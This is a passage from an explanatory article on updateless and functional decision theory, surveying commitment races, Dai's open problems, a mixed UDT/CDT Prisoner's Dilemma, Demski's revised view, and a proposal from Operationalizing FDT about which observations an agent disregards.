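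Soto argues that the problem may grow with agents' intelligence, because as they become better at cooperating, they also become better at exploiting each other. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent agents would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they would coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

### Where the theory stands

In 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* presented choosing policies and reasoning about logical counterfactuals as promising directions for research. By September 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track, and thought that work on it had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised. Dai listed seven open problems, including commitment races, the lack of a working way to be updateless about logic, and the lack of an account of what would follow if a program returned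 a different output. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.

Another case on the list is a population in which nearly everyone follows UDT, a few people follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. In Lewis's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two followers of UDT who each expect a partner like themselves leave the $1,000 and get $1,000,000 each. A follower of CDT paired with one of them takes the $1,000 and gets $1,001,000. The followers of CDT do better, so they have no reason to switch. One reply is that anyone profits from being paired with someone who wrongly believes their choices are linked, so the case shows only that this mistake loses money. But the case still counts against the claim that agents who care about results will always want to become updateless.

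Demski's view also changed. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes an earlier hope that UDT agents would cooperate by choosing policies that give others a reason to cooperate, or by treating their own cooperation as evidence about other UDT agents. Demski concluded that neither idea works without a further breakthrough, and that the breakthrough probably wouldn't look much like UDT.

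*Operationalizing FDT*, a recent paper, narrows what an agent should disregard to observations that depend on the action it is considering. A hitchhiker who has reached the city forgets being there, because the rescue depended on whether the hitchhiker would pay. If the same rule covered calculations, Drescher's agent would have to forget the prediction it had worked out. An agent following the rule would have no reason to forget a digit of pi, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice, so it would keep its $100. The rule removes the need to choose when to stop thinking, but it still requires a way to work out what depends on the agent's decision, which is also a problem for FDT.

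*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a post on the 2026 argument over Bentham's Bulldog's critique, urges supporters of FDT to say openly what they believe about worlds other than the one they observe. In the discussion of the post, Dai replied that the first description of UDT had done so. Disregarding observations fits well with the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us, or that all possible worlds are real, but Dai said it was still unclear what view of reality would make sense of disregarding calculations.
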